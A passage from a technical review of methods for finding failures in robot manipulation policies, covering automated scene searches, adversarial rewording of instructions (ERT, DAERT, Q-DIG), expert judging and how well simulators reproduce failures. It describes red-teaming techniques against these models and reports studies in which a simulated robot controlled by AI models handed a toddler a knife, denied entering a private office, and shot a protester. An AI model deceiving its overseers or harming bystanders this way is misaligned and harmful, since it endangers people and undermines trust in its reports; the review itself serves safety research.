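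This example supports the argument that people have poor intuitions about what will break a policy. But the researchers put table height on the list themselves, so the example doesn't show that a program found something people would have missed. RoboART makes one pass through a fixed list, so it isn't an automated search in the sense used so far. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using earlier predictions to choose further changes as future work.

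They used the predictions to decide where to collect more training data. They recorded about 100 demonstrations for each of the three changes predicted to do the most harm (blue light, table height and a blue mat). Further training on these demonstrations raised the hybrid policy's success two- to sevenfold under the same conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lights and mat colors. They did not compare this with training on data from conditions that the method had predicted to be harmless, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra variety in the data.

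### Learning where grasps fail

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate model, much as Bhatt and colleagues did for scenarios with a person. A surrogate is a statistical model that predicts test outcomes with little computation. Each simulated scene contained one of seven objects, such as an apple, a spoon or a sponge, and the robot had to pick it up. The search varied the object's type, orientation, and position within an area of about 45 by 40 simulated centimeters.

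After each test, the program retrains the surrogate on all the results so far. In one version, it then gives each candidate scene the score

score = α · p_fail + (1 − α) · d

Here p_fail is the predicted probability of failure, and d is the scene's distance from the scenes already tested, scaled between 0 and 1. The weight α rises from near 0 to 0.85 during the run, so the program explores widely at first and later concentrates on likely failures.

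Each run had 200 tests, and Kanwal and colleagues repeated every run ten times. The table gives median failure rates, using whichever version of the search did best on each policy.

| Policy | Random scenes | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |

A search that selected scenes only for their difference from earlier ones beat random choice by at most 1.5 points, so nearly all of the gain comes from the surrogate.

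Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T as a fall in its success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate was lower because the search ran more of its tests on scenes where GR00T fails, not because the policy changed.

Finding more failures also didn't always mean finding more varied ones. The version of the search that found the most failures for GR00T found them on a median of 84.8% of the seven objects, compared with 95.7% for random testing. Another version reached 97.1% while finding almost as many failures. A search can raise its failure count by returning to the same weakness, as with the genetic algorithm that Jiang and colleagues used.

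### Searching a map of earlier failures

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate program to find conditions that make a manipulation policy fail. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards. In the simpler version, the program picks changes from a fixed list, such as a black table and then dimmer light, until the policy fails. For a cube-lifting task, the list had 21 changes to the colors of the cube, table and robot, the sizes of the cube and table, and the lighting.

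The more ambitious version is meant to search beyond the list. A neural network first arranges labeled rollouts in a 512-dimensional space, placing successes near other successes and failures near other failures. The search program then moves through this space and earns a reward for landing near a failure. It assumes that each new point has the same outcome as the nearest known rollout, instead of running a new one.

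This makes the search very fast, but it depends heavily on the initial rollouts. Sagar and colleagues chose the conditions for those rollouts from experience of what tends to cause failures. If none of those conditions is similar to the ones that expose a particular weakness, nothing directs the search toward it.

Given two rollouts, the trained program correctly identified which one had failed in 76% to 84% of cases across three simulated tasks. The best general vision-language model averaged 54.3%, barely better than guessing, but it had seen only five examples, while the program had learned from a full set of labeled rollouts. According to the paper's summary, the method finds up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities than such models, but this comparison measures how well each method ranks rollouts, not how many different failures it finds.

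On changes that were not in its training data, the program's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%. On a real UR5e arm, it ranked four objects, including a piece of bread that was new to it, by how likely the policy was to fail with them, and the order matched the real trials. A random order would match once in 24 attempts, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. In an example from the slides by Sagar and colleagues, the program rates the policy as more likely to fail with a Fanta bottle than with a water bottle.

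Retraining provided a better test here than it did for RoboART. Sagar and colleagues trained the cube-lifting policy further on the failures that the program ranked highest, and accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on the same amount of data from three other failures raised it to 75.4%, and training on seven times as much data, covering all known failures, raised it to 85.5%. The choice of failures apparently mattered more than the amount of data, though the results were erratic, and training on six failures made the policy slightly worse.

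### Which failures each search could reveal

What these four methods could find depended on what they varied and what they recorded.

| Study | Could reveal | Could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | semantic confusion between the target and a hazard; collisions; some recovery breakdowns | hazards without a rule; failures caused by wording |
| Majumdar and colleagues | visible conditions that lower success | what the robot does wrong; recovery; effects of weight or friction |
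| Kanwal and colleagues | affordance errors and inaccurate grasps, without telling them apart | choosing the wrong object, since there was only one |
| Sagar and colleagues | colors, sizes, objects and lighting that lower success | what the robot does wrong; weaknesses unlike those in the starting data |

Some failures look like semantic confusion. In one scene, the robot was told to put a bowl on a plate, but it instead carried a knife balanced on the bowl's edge to the plate. In another, an annotator replaced a moka pot with a book, and the robot set the book on the lit stove.

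However, the robot may have reached for the usual place and taken whatever was there, rather than mistaking the book for a moka pot. With an empty instruction, π0 still completed 47.1% of the ordinary tasks, so it must often rely on the layout of the scene. Its rate of unsafe events also stayed high without an instruction, at 81.9%.

Knocking over a wine bottle may be a different problem. Zhang and colleagues examined which parts of the image the policies gave most weight to in a few rollouts. The policies gave a lot of weight to the knife in most of the scenes where it was the hazard, but almost none to a wine bottle in the arm's path. That would fit a policy that mistakes the knife for its target but overlooks the bottle, though these weights can't establish the cause.

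Some of the other examples are recovery breakdowns. One robot tried to open a middle drawer while the open drawer below blocked it, and kept pushing with more than 100 N. Another repeatedly hit the table while trying to grasp a package of cream cheese. Nobody disturbed either robot, and the failures were detected because a rule recorded the force or the repeated impacts.

Several results suggest that many of the failures weren't edge cases, although none of the four studies measured how narrow its failures were across the whole search space. GR00T failed in more than a third of random scenes, and a simple surrogate could learn where the failures lay from fewer than 200 tests. Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor to stop π0 before an unsafe event. On two tasks left out of its training, the monitor reduced unsafe events from 98.3% to 46.7%, so the events must have something in common across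 tasks.

Sagar and colleagues came closest to finding the boundary between success and failure when they varied the strength of a red light in five steps. A policy that had learned to lift a cube in normal light failed at the two brightest settings and succeeded at the three dimmest. In this small test, the failures covered a continuous range of bright light.

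## Searching over the wording of instructions

The searches over shapes and scenes kept the instruction fixed or tested policies that don't take one, so they couldn't show whether semantic confusions are found mainly by people. If finding them takes human common sense, a program that varies only the wording should find few. Several such programs now exist, and they often make policies fail. It's less clear how many of these failures come from misunderstanding the instruction, or whether ordinary users would run into them.

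### Embodied Red Teaming

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, introduced an early program of this kind, ERT. It looks for instructions c₁ to c_N that minimize

Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − Div({c₁, …, c_N}), where every cᵢ is feasible

- R(π, c) is the success rate of the policy π on instruction c.
- Div measures how much the instructions differ from one another.
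- An instruction is feasible if the scene allows it and it describes a task the robot has trained on.

In practice, the program works like this:

1. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene, a bare task name such as "open_drawer", and a request for instructions that would challenge the robot.
2. It writes five sets of instructions, and the program keeps the most varied set.
3. The policy attempts each instruction in simulation, and a rule checks whether it succeeded.
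4. The program adds the failed instructions to the prompt as examples and returns to step 2.

| Test | Success with the benchmark's instructions | Success with ERT's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser on CALVIN | 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser on RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA picking up a Coke can | 76% | 30.8% |

Only the CALVIN row compares a program with people. Crowd workers wrote CALVIN's 400 or so instructions, while RLBench's came from templates and the Coke can test had only one. Even on CALVIN, the comparison is lopsided, because the crowd workers weren't trying to make the policy fail and the policy had trained on their sentences. When GPT-4o rephrased those sentences without a picture or any feedback, success fell to 66.9%. About 60% of the drop on CALVIN could therefore come from unfamiliar wording of any kind.

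Karnik and colleagues also skipped step 4 in the other two tests, because the first batch of instructions caused so many failures. The drops in success there came from instructions a model wrote after one look at the scene, without learning from the policy's failures. On CALVIN, further rounds lowered success more.

Some of the instructions may not describe the task properly. The paper prints seven that OpenVLA failed in the Coke can test, and three don't mention lifting the can. One is "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can." A robot that grasped the can without lifting it would have followed this instruction but failed the check.

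Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured this problem in their own test set. All 240 paraphrases had passed a language model's check, but one of the researchers judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. When they counted only the valid paraphrases, the losses stayed within the original margins of error. Invalid instructions can therefore inflate a list of failures even if they are not the main reason that rewording hurts a policy.

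### Why a search for failures repeats itself

Suppose one instruction makes a policy fail in 95% of trials, and fifty quite different ones each make it fail in 90%. A program rewarded only for causing failures gets an average reward of 0.95 if it always writes the first instruction, but about 0.90 if it uses all 51 equally, so its best strategy is to repeat the first.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it makes the program more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward early on. The program may then stop trying alternatives before it finds the other fifty.

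*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAERT, a method designed to prevent this. They tested it on π0 and OpenVLA, and it cut the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%. According to Failure First's web summary of the same title, those two figures are for π0 on LIBERO, and OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 6.25%.

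According to the summary, the method keeps its instructions varied by scoring each possible next word on the average result of the ways the sentence could continue, rather than on the single best continuation. This favors openings that can lead to many different failures. Filters reject instructions that are longer than 50 words or that score below 0.6 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. Given what Li and colleagues found, some instructions that change the task probably still pass these filters.

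### One instruction for each style

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DIG, which seeks variety differently, by filling an archive much like the grid that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used for scenarios involving a person. The archive has eight cells, one for each style of instruction: step-by-step directions, uncommon vocabulary, phrasing meant for a human, adverbs such as "gently", unnecessary detail, wordiness, slang, and references to senses the robot may lack.

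GPT-4o rewrites a stored instruction in one of these styles, using a picture of the scene. The policy attempts the new instruction several times, and a separate request to GPT-4o decides which style it actually belongs to. The score that decides which instruction stays in a cell is

J(c) = p(1 − p)

where p is the policy's success rate on instruction c. The score peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, drops to 0.09 at 90% success, and is zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails. Each cell therefore keeps the most borderline instruction found, which isn't necessarily the one that causes the most failures. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score to avoid unrealistic instructions that no policy could follow. But a perfectly ordinary sentence that always fails scores zero too.

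Q-DIG filled 97% of the cells on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that share one scene, and 91% on the simulator SimplerEnv. ERT filled about 33% on both, and plain rephrasing filled 36% and 39%. Q-DIG's higher coverage is predictable, since only Q-DIG targeted those eight styles. The three methods' instructions were about equally varied on a measure based on shared word sequences, but Q-DIG's were more varied on a measure based on sentence meaning.

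The cells also group instructions by wording rather than by what the robot does. Slang and uncommon vocabulary could both send the arm to the same wrong object, and an instruction can fill an empty cell even if the policy follows it every time. High coverage therefore doesn't mean Q-DIG found eight kinds of failure.

Both searches found wordings that were more damaging than those from plain rephrasing for two of the three policies tested on LIBERO-Goal. The figures below come from instructions set aside for evaluation and predate any retraining on the new wordings.

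| Policy | Original instructions | Rephrased | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

For GR00T, a search was hardly necessary, because simple rephrasing already removed most of its successes.

### How natural the instructions sound

Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 people to judge the instructions. For each of five tasks, participants saw pictures of the scene before and after. They wrote two instructions of their own, one phrased naturally and one meant to confuse the robot. They then saw one instruction from each method in random order, ranked the three by how human they sounded, and rated each on a seven-point scale.

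Q-DIG had the best average rank (1.67), statistically significantly ahead of rephrasing (2.10) and ERT (2.24). In the ratings, Q-DIG beat ERT by 1.07 points but did not differ significantly from rephrasing.

These results support the claim that Q-DIG's instructions sound more human than ERT's, but they don't show that people would use Q-DIG's instructions, because an instruction can rank first among three awkward ones. The results also depend heavily on which instructions the participants saw, since there was only one per method for each task.

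### From a reworded instruction to a can that doesn't move

Srikanth and colleagues also tried some of Q-DIG's instructions on a real Kinova arm. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 50 demonstrations for each of two pushing tasks and found the instructions by running the search in a simulated copy of the setup. The project page, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, lists the exact wording of the instructions for pushing a Coke can.

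| Instruction | Real arm | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The original request to push the Coke can | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| A step-by-step version that ends with pushing "the can" gently | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A casual request to move "the coca cola beverage container with some force, please" | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
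| A list of steps that ends "apply force, shift can forward, retract arm" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The "aluminum beverage container" sentence is odd but harmless, and a person looking at the table would know what to do. The robot pushed the can in nine of ten trials with the original wording, so it could make the movement, but it never completed the push with the new wording.

The results in the table suggest that the name "coke can" mattered. The two instructions that kept it had 18 successes in 20 real trials, while the two that renamed the can had 5 in 20. Dropping the verb "push" doesn't by itself cause failure, since the last instruction also lacks it and still worked well. But four instructions that differ in many ways aren't enough to establish which words caused the failures.

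Srikanth and colleagues then relabeled some of the demonstrations with other instructions from Q-DIG and retrained the policy, without adding new demonstrations. Success on the "aluminum beverage container" instruction, which was not among the new labels, rose from 0 to 7 out of 10.

The paper gives only success rates for these trials, so it's unclear whether the arm went to the wrong place, stood still or missed the can. Failure First describes the robot's movement in one of DAERT's simulated cases. The original task was to put a carton of milk in a basket, and the new instruction added that the robot should orient the carton correctly and not disturb anything else. The robot often reached for the right carton, hesitated and knocked it over. Someone watching the video would probably call this a grasp failure, even though the new wording triggered it.

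### Meaning, phrasing or motor control

If a robot fails under one wording of an instruction but completes the same task in the same scene under another, poor motor control can't be the main cause of the failure. It is harder to tell whether the policy took the first wording to mean something else or the wording was just unlike the instructions in its training data.

Several results suggest that unfamiliar phrasing can cause failures. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time, although the second is plainer. For π0, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points, even though the task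 was the same.

Retraining results support the same explanation. Li and colleagues found that a single paraphrase lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. The drop disappeared after they trained the policy further on its existing demonstrations with paraphrased instructions. The same amount of extra training with the original instructions left a drop of 32 points.

A failure caused by unfamiliar phrasing can still be a semantic confusion, because that label depends on what the robot does. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA versions on a fixed set of 4,092 paraphrases. Success fell by 23 to 52 points, and renaming objects lowered it more than rewording the action. The paper attributes 80% to 96% of the failures to the arm taking a different path from the one the task required, and the rest to errors in executing the right movement.

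In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction or the scene in 381 rollouts of π0.5, usually so that the robot had to do something new. The robot carried out the original task anyway in 52% of the rollouts, and another task it had been trained on in 15%. Only 4% had no coherent movement. For example, when the robot was asked to put a plate on a cabinet, it neatly put a bowl there.

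Most of these changes altered the task, so they weren't paraphrases. But if a policy matches each instruction to the nearest one from its training, a new name for an object from training could also trigger the wrong task. The result would look much like the wrong-object failures that people recorded on the SO-101 arm.

Failures caused by changing one word resemble edge cases, since the policy succeeds with almost the same sentence. Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the wordings that made OpenVLA fail. With far more data, Watts and Cui found some patterns. They used a language model to condense thousands of scored phrasings into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Rewriting instructions by these rules raised π0's success by a relative 16% to 27% on twelve tasks that were not used to derive the rules. Other effects did not carry over from one task to another.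 Adding the word "purple" to an instruction about an eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

### Policies that barely use the instruction

A search over wording can expose failures only in a policy that responds to wording. In most LIBERO scenes, the image is enough to identify the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that, with no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time on average and π0.5 succeeded 51.7%.

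Srikanth and colleagues chose LIBERO-Goal after finding that the policies solved other LIBERO tasks from the images alone. Failure First reports that Tong and colleagues left out π0.5 for a similar reason. The large drops in success therefore come partly from choosing policies and tasks in which language matters, and may not occur with others.

Li and colleagues tested whether a policy's success depends on the instruction by giving it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. If the robot still completed the original task, its success didn't depend on the instruction. Paraphrases lowered success only where this dependence was high, which was on all four LIBERO suites for the original OpenVLA but only on LIBERO-Goal for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

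A policy can therefore do well in a wording search because it ignores the words, which is a serious semantic failure. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six policies an empty instruction on LIBERO-Goal. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Two versions of GR00T completed a task in 61% to 73% of episodes when the instruction described an impossible action.

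ERT and Q-DIG aren't designed to find this, because they try to propose only feasible instructions and check only whether the robot completed the intended task.

### Would people run into these failures?

Watts and Cui came closest to comparing human and machine wording on the same policy. They showed 37 people, aged 11 to 85, videos of simulated tasks and asked how they would request each one from a child, an adult and a robot. The participants never saw the official instructions. Gemini generated two more sets of instructions, one natural and one deliberately convoluted. The policy was a version of π0 already trained on rephrased instructions.

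| Source of the wording | Number of instructions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Official instructions | 12 | 36.1% |
| Gemini, natural | 186 | 26.0% |
| Gemini, convoluted | 72 | 24.5% |
| People | 363 | 23.0% |

People's everyday requests lowered the policy's success rate about as much as sentences that Gemini had made convoluted on purpose. The scenes, simulator and success checker were the same for every set of instructions, so neither hardware nor human judgment can explain the result. Users would evidently run into wording failures often, without trying to cause them. But Gemini had no feedback from the policy when it wrote its instructions, so this wasn't a test of automated search. The success rates also don't show whether the robot failed in the same way for each set.

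A program can find semantic failures without a person writing the instructions if its search space includes wording. None of these studies shows that the program finds the failures users would encounter. The 40 participants in the Q-DIG study wrote up to 200 natural instructions and 200 meant to confuse the robot. Testing the robot on these instructions could have provided a direct comparison, but Srikanth and colleagues report no robot trials with either set.

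## Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the hardware

People usually test policies on real robots, and programs usually test them in simulators. Few studies isolate a single choice as well as Watts and Cui's comparison of instructions, but several depart from this pairing. In some, people judged simulated rollouts or invented conditions for a simulator, and in another, an automated system tested policies on real arms. If a kind of failure still appears with a different tester or in a different setting, finding it doesn't depend on the tester or setting that was replaced.

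### Experts judging simulated household tasks

In the household study by Rasouli and colleagues, people only judged simulated rollouts. The policy, which builds on π0.5 and controls a two-armed mobile robot, had won the 2025 competition for BEHAVIOR-1K, a fixed benchmark of everyday activities. It attempted 50 tasks from the benchmark, such as boxing books or clearing food into the fridge, ten times each from different starting positions.

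The researchers divided the 500 recordings among eight robotics experts, who noted what caused the errors in each subgoal. They then grouped the causes into ten categories.

| Category | What the robot did | Closest failure class |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp failure | couldn't grasp or pick up the object | affordance error or inaccuracy |
| Placement failure | found no proper place for the object, or chose a wrong one | semantic confusion or inaccuracy |
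| Collision | hit furniture, walls or objects | no clear fit |
| Order confusion | did the steps in the wrong order | semantic confusion, broadly understood |
| Task confusion | performed steps that belong to a different task | semantic confusion |
| Semantic confusion | confused one object with another | semantic confusion |
| Improper handling | failed to hold or carry an object properly | affordance error or inaccuracy |
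| Skill failure | failed at an action such as opening, closing or flipping | affordance error or inaccuracy |
| Navigation failure | failed to position itself, locate the target or find a safe path | no clear fit |
| Abrupt termination | stopped midway | unclear |

In the paper's main bar chart, each failure category counts at most once per task, however many of the ten trials it affected. By this count, grasp failure is the most common category, and collisions are also frequent. When every occurrence counts, order confusion becomes more common than collision and nearly as common as placement failure. The first count shows how many tasks a problem affects, and the second also reflects how often the policy repeats it.

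Many of the grasp failures look like affordance errors. In most of these, the robot had no clear way to grip the object where it lay and needed to move it first. A typical case is a book lying flat on a table, which the robot has to slide to the edge before picking up. Other grasps failed because the robot misjudged the object's depth or position, which is closer to inaccuracy.

Semantic mistakes appeared under several headings. The robot put a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge. It also picked up an object with each hand before opening the cabinet where the objects belonged.

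The experts found semantic confusions and apparent affordance errors without using a real robot or choosing any of the tests. The study can't show whether human judges were necessary, because no program labeled the same recordings. It also reports no check of whether two experts would label the same video the same way. None of the ten categories covers recovery, so if a robot missed a plate and never tried again, the experts probably labeled that a grasp failure.

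Rasouli and colleagues then turned some of what people can see in the videos into rules. The benchmark's own score is the share of the N subgoals that hold at the end, Q = (1/N) Σ gᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 if subgoal i holds and 0 if it doesn't. Their stricter version is

sQ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ · pᵢ · hᵢ

- pᵢ is 0 if an object that should stand upright ends up tilted by more than 30°, and 1 otherwise.
- hᵢ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, such as a plate or a toaster, and 1 otherwise.

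In one rollout, the robot put three appliances into a cabinet but dropped one of them, a mixer, and left the cabinet open. The benchmark's score is 3/4, and the stricter score is 2/4. Another score also penalizes the robot for knocking down other objects it has to use, such as a chopping board, or shifting them by more than 10 cm.

On 20 of the tasks, the winning policy's average score fell only from 0.256 to 0.239 under the stricter version. The drop is small partly because the robot often missed the subgoal anyway when it mishandled an object. The rules still recorded mishandled target objects on 17 of the 20 tasks.

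### Conditions that people invented for a simulator

None of the scene searches described earlier included mirrors. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of testing robots with mirrors from a test of self-recognition in animals. Its benchmark, RoboDojo-Mirror, adds one upright mirror, two mirrors or a mirrored tabletop to the simulated tasks of an existing benchmark. It leaves the goals, success rules and policies unchanged.

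All five policies did worse under every mirror condition. Averaged over the three conditions, success fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points depending on the policy, and the largest drop on the mirrored tabletop was 62.5 points.

A mirror is also an obstacle, so the researchers repeated the tests with non-reflective panels of the same shape in the same places. Between 50% and 88% of the mirror-specific failures happened without recorded contact between the robot and the panel. The robots' movements suggest that they sometimes reached for an object's reflection and sometimes misjudged where the real object was.

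Reaching for a reflection resembles semantic confusion because the robot goes for the wrong target, although it may have understood the instruction correctly. Misjudging the real object's position is an inaccuracy. Neither failure looks like an edge case, at least in scenes with a mirror, because success fell under all three arrangements.

Two of the policies, π0.5 and FastWAM, also did worse on a real robot when mirrors were present, so the problem isn't just an artifact of how the simulator draws reflections. The important human contribution was the idea of using a mirror. Once someone has added one to the simulator, a program could vary its position and angle as easily as it varies a bottle's position.

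*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then while the models controlled a simulated robot. These general-purpose models take in text and images but, unlike VLAs, were not trained to move an arm.

In the written version, the models nearly always behaved well. With the simulated robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the rates don't reflect real-world behavior.

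The same people proposed the scenarios in both versions, so the contrast must come from something else. The researchers attribute it largely to the models' poor understanding of their surroundings when they had to act. Exposing these failures therefore required carrying out the scenarios as well as writing them, and a simulated robot was sufficient for this.

The choice of judge matters here too, because a checker that confirmed only the delivery of the knife would have recorded a success.

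Simulation also lets people test scenes that would be irresponsible to try on hardware. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models steered a simulated, armed delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. Three of the five models never shot anyone. The shootings are failures of judgment rather than manipulation, but they illustrate a limit on human testing with real robots, since a tester standing next to the arm will avoid some of the most revealing scenes because they are dangerous.

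### Automated trials on real arms

AutoEval, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, reverses the usual pairing by automating trials on real robots. It runs this loop:

1. The robot and the objects begin in one of the task's normal starting positions.
2. The policy under test controls the arm for a fixed number of steps.
3. A success classifier examines the final camera image and answers a question such as whether the drawer is open.
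4. A second policy, trained only for this purpose, restores the scene, for example by taking the eggplant back out of the sink.
5. Another classifier checks the restored scene. If the reset failed, the second policy tries again, and after repeated failures the system messages a person on call.

The success classifier is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes to collect. The reset policy learned from about 100 demonstrations. Setting up a new task takes a person one to three hours.

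Zhou and colleagues compared AutoEval with human evaluation by running six policies on five tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, putting a plastic eggplant into a sink, putting it into a basket, and folding a cloth. They ran 50 rollouts of each policy on each task with each method. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

They also measured how badly AutoEval misordered the policies. Let Rᵢ be the success rate of policy i in the human-run trials, and let N be the number of policies. The mean maximum rank violation is

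MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

where the maximum covers only those policies j that the two methods rank differently relative to i, and is zero if there are none. AutoEval scored 0.015, so when it put two policies in the wrong order, their real success rates were usually close.

On these tasks, replacing the human judge with a classifier barely changed the success rates. But the classifier gives only a yes or no based on the final image, so a person still has to watch the saved videos to judge how the robot failed.

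Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the eggplant trials and found three that the system had wrongly recorded as successes, which they attribute to failed resets. Presumably, the eggplant was still in the sink when the next trial began, so the final image showed it in the right place whatever the policy did.

AutoEval's handling of collisions could also hide real failures. When the robot hits something hard enough to stop a motor, AutoEval restarts the motor, repeats the trial and leaves the interrupted one out of the success rate. The user's report lists the number of motor restarts, but not as policy failures. A human tester would probably count slamming into the sink as a failure.

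The hardware also changes over a long run. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy on the same drawer task 450 times over about 11 hours. The results stayed within 10% for the first 350 trials, but the success rate began to fall after roughly eight hours. They attribute the decline to overheating motors and now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. An automated search on hardware would need a similar precaution. Otherwise, failures caused by hot motors could look like failures caused by the conditions tested last.

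AutoEval repeats fixed tasks from varied starting positions but doesn't vary the lighting, the camera angle or the surrounding objects. It isn't a search, so it can't show what a program would find if it could choose the conditions. It does automate the resets and the scoring, which a search on real robots would need, and the method that Liao and colleagues tested on hardware provides a way to choose the next trial.

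The same study also indicates how much results can differ between simulation and the real robot. Zhou and colleagues ran the drawer and eggplant tasks in simulated copies of the real scenes. A reproduction of π0 did very poorly at putting the eggplant into the simulated sink but often succeeded on the real arm. A search in that simulator could have returned many failures that the real robot didn't have.

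### Does simulation reproduce the kind of failure?

Some failures carry over from simulation to hardware, such as those on the deformed plugs that Goel and colleagues printed. But most simulator validations compare success rates or policy rankings, not the reasons for failure.

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) also checked the reasons. Their simulator is a video world model, a neural network that generates the camera images a robot would see after a given movement. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the model then generates the next images. They trained the model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils in one bin and trash in another.

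Seven versions of π0.5 ran on the real robot and in the video model, from 36 or 37 matching starting scenes per version. Trained annotators, who didn't know which videos were real, judged whether the robot went for the right object, lifted it and placed it correctly. Each failed rollout was classified by the first step that went wrong.

The next table shows how often a generated rollout ended in the same category as the matching real one. In the middle column, the model replayed the movements from the real trial. In the last column, the policy reacted to the generated images, as it would in an actual test.

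| Outcome on the real robot | Same outcome with replayed movements | Same outcome with the policy reacting |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't follow the instruction | 91% | 61% |
| Failed to lift the object | 72% | 80% |
| Failed to place the object | 47% | 31% |
| No failure | 38% | 53% |
| Average | 62% | 56% |

With four categories, the average would be 25% if the generated outcome were unrelated to the real one. The model does much better than that overall, but only slightly better for placing failures. More than two-thirds of the rollouts that failed at placing on the real robot ended differently in the generated video.

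The 80% for lifting may partly reflect a video model in which objects are generally too hard to lift. Such a model would match most of the real lifting failures, but it would also turn real successes into failures, and this one reproduced only 53% of the successes.

Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100%, because a real robot that starts twice from the same scene can succeed once and fail once. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Results from conventional simulators can also vary between runs. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning household policy with its published settings, its scores on three tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27%.

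Tseng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.929 between real and generated success rates. This looks much better than the match by category, partly because each of the 21 data points combines one policy with one criterion, and the criteria differ greatly in difficulty. On average, the policies followed the instruction for about 80% of the objects, lifted 50% and placed 23%. Predicting these three averages for every policy would be enough to reach a correlation of about 0.76.

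*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied another video model to RoboArena. Eight policies acted in generated video that started from the first camera images of real RoboArena sessions. The language model GPT-4o scored the rollouts from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their positions on the real leaderboard.

In one pair of videos, a policy picks the wrong object both on the real robot and in the generated scene. This is a single example, but it shows that a semantic confusion can carry over between the two.

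The video model's scenes were usually stable before the robot touched an object, but afterwards the object sometimes fell apart or changed into an unrealistic shape. When that happens, the video can't show whether the real grasp would have held.

Jeon and colleagues designed the scoring to limit the effect of scene breakdowns. If the scene breaks down when the robot touches the target, the rollout gets 3 points to credit the policy for reaching the object. This helps with ranking, but it can't show whether the policy would have failed, or how.

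The automatic judge, GPT-4o, made errors of its own. In a comparison of about 100 rollouts, its scores averaged about one point higher than people's, and it sometimes gave full or nearly full marks when nothing in the scene had moved. This leniency has little effect on a ranking if it applies equally to all policies, but anyone who looks only for low scores will miss failures.

Conventional simulators calculate contact from physical laws, so objects don't dissolve. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, compared such a simulator with a real Franka arm, using tasks that come with explicit safety rules. In one group of tasks, for example, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. The rule has the form

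¬lifted W closed

where ¬ means "not" and W means that the left side has to hold until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. In simulation, a program checks the rules at every step. Between 6% and 21% of each trained policy's successful rollouts broke a rule on the way to the goal.

The comparison covered three policies in four settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts for each of the twelve combinations. The settings involved retrieving an object from clutter and opening a drawer without knocking anything over.

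| Measure | Correlation between simulation and the real arm |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Rate of rule violations | 0.09 |

The three policies ranked in the same order for safe success in simulation and on the real arm in all four settings. However, simulation did not usefully predict how often they would break a rule. In six cases, one policy had a higher violation rate than another in simulation, but the same policy had the higher rate in real trials in only two of them.

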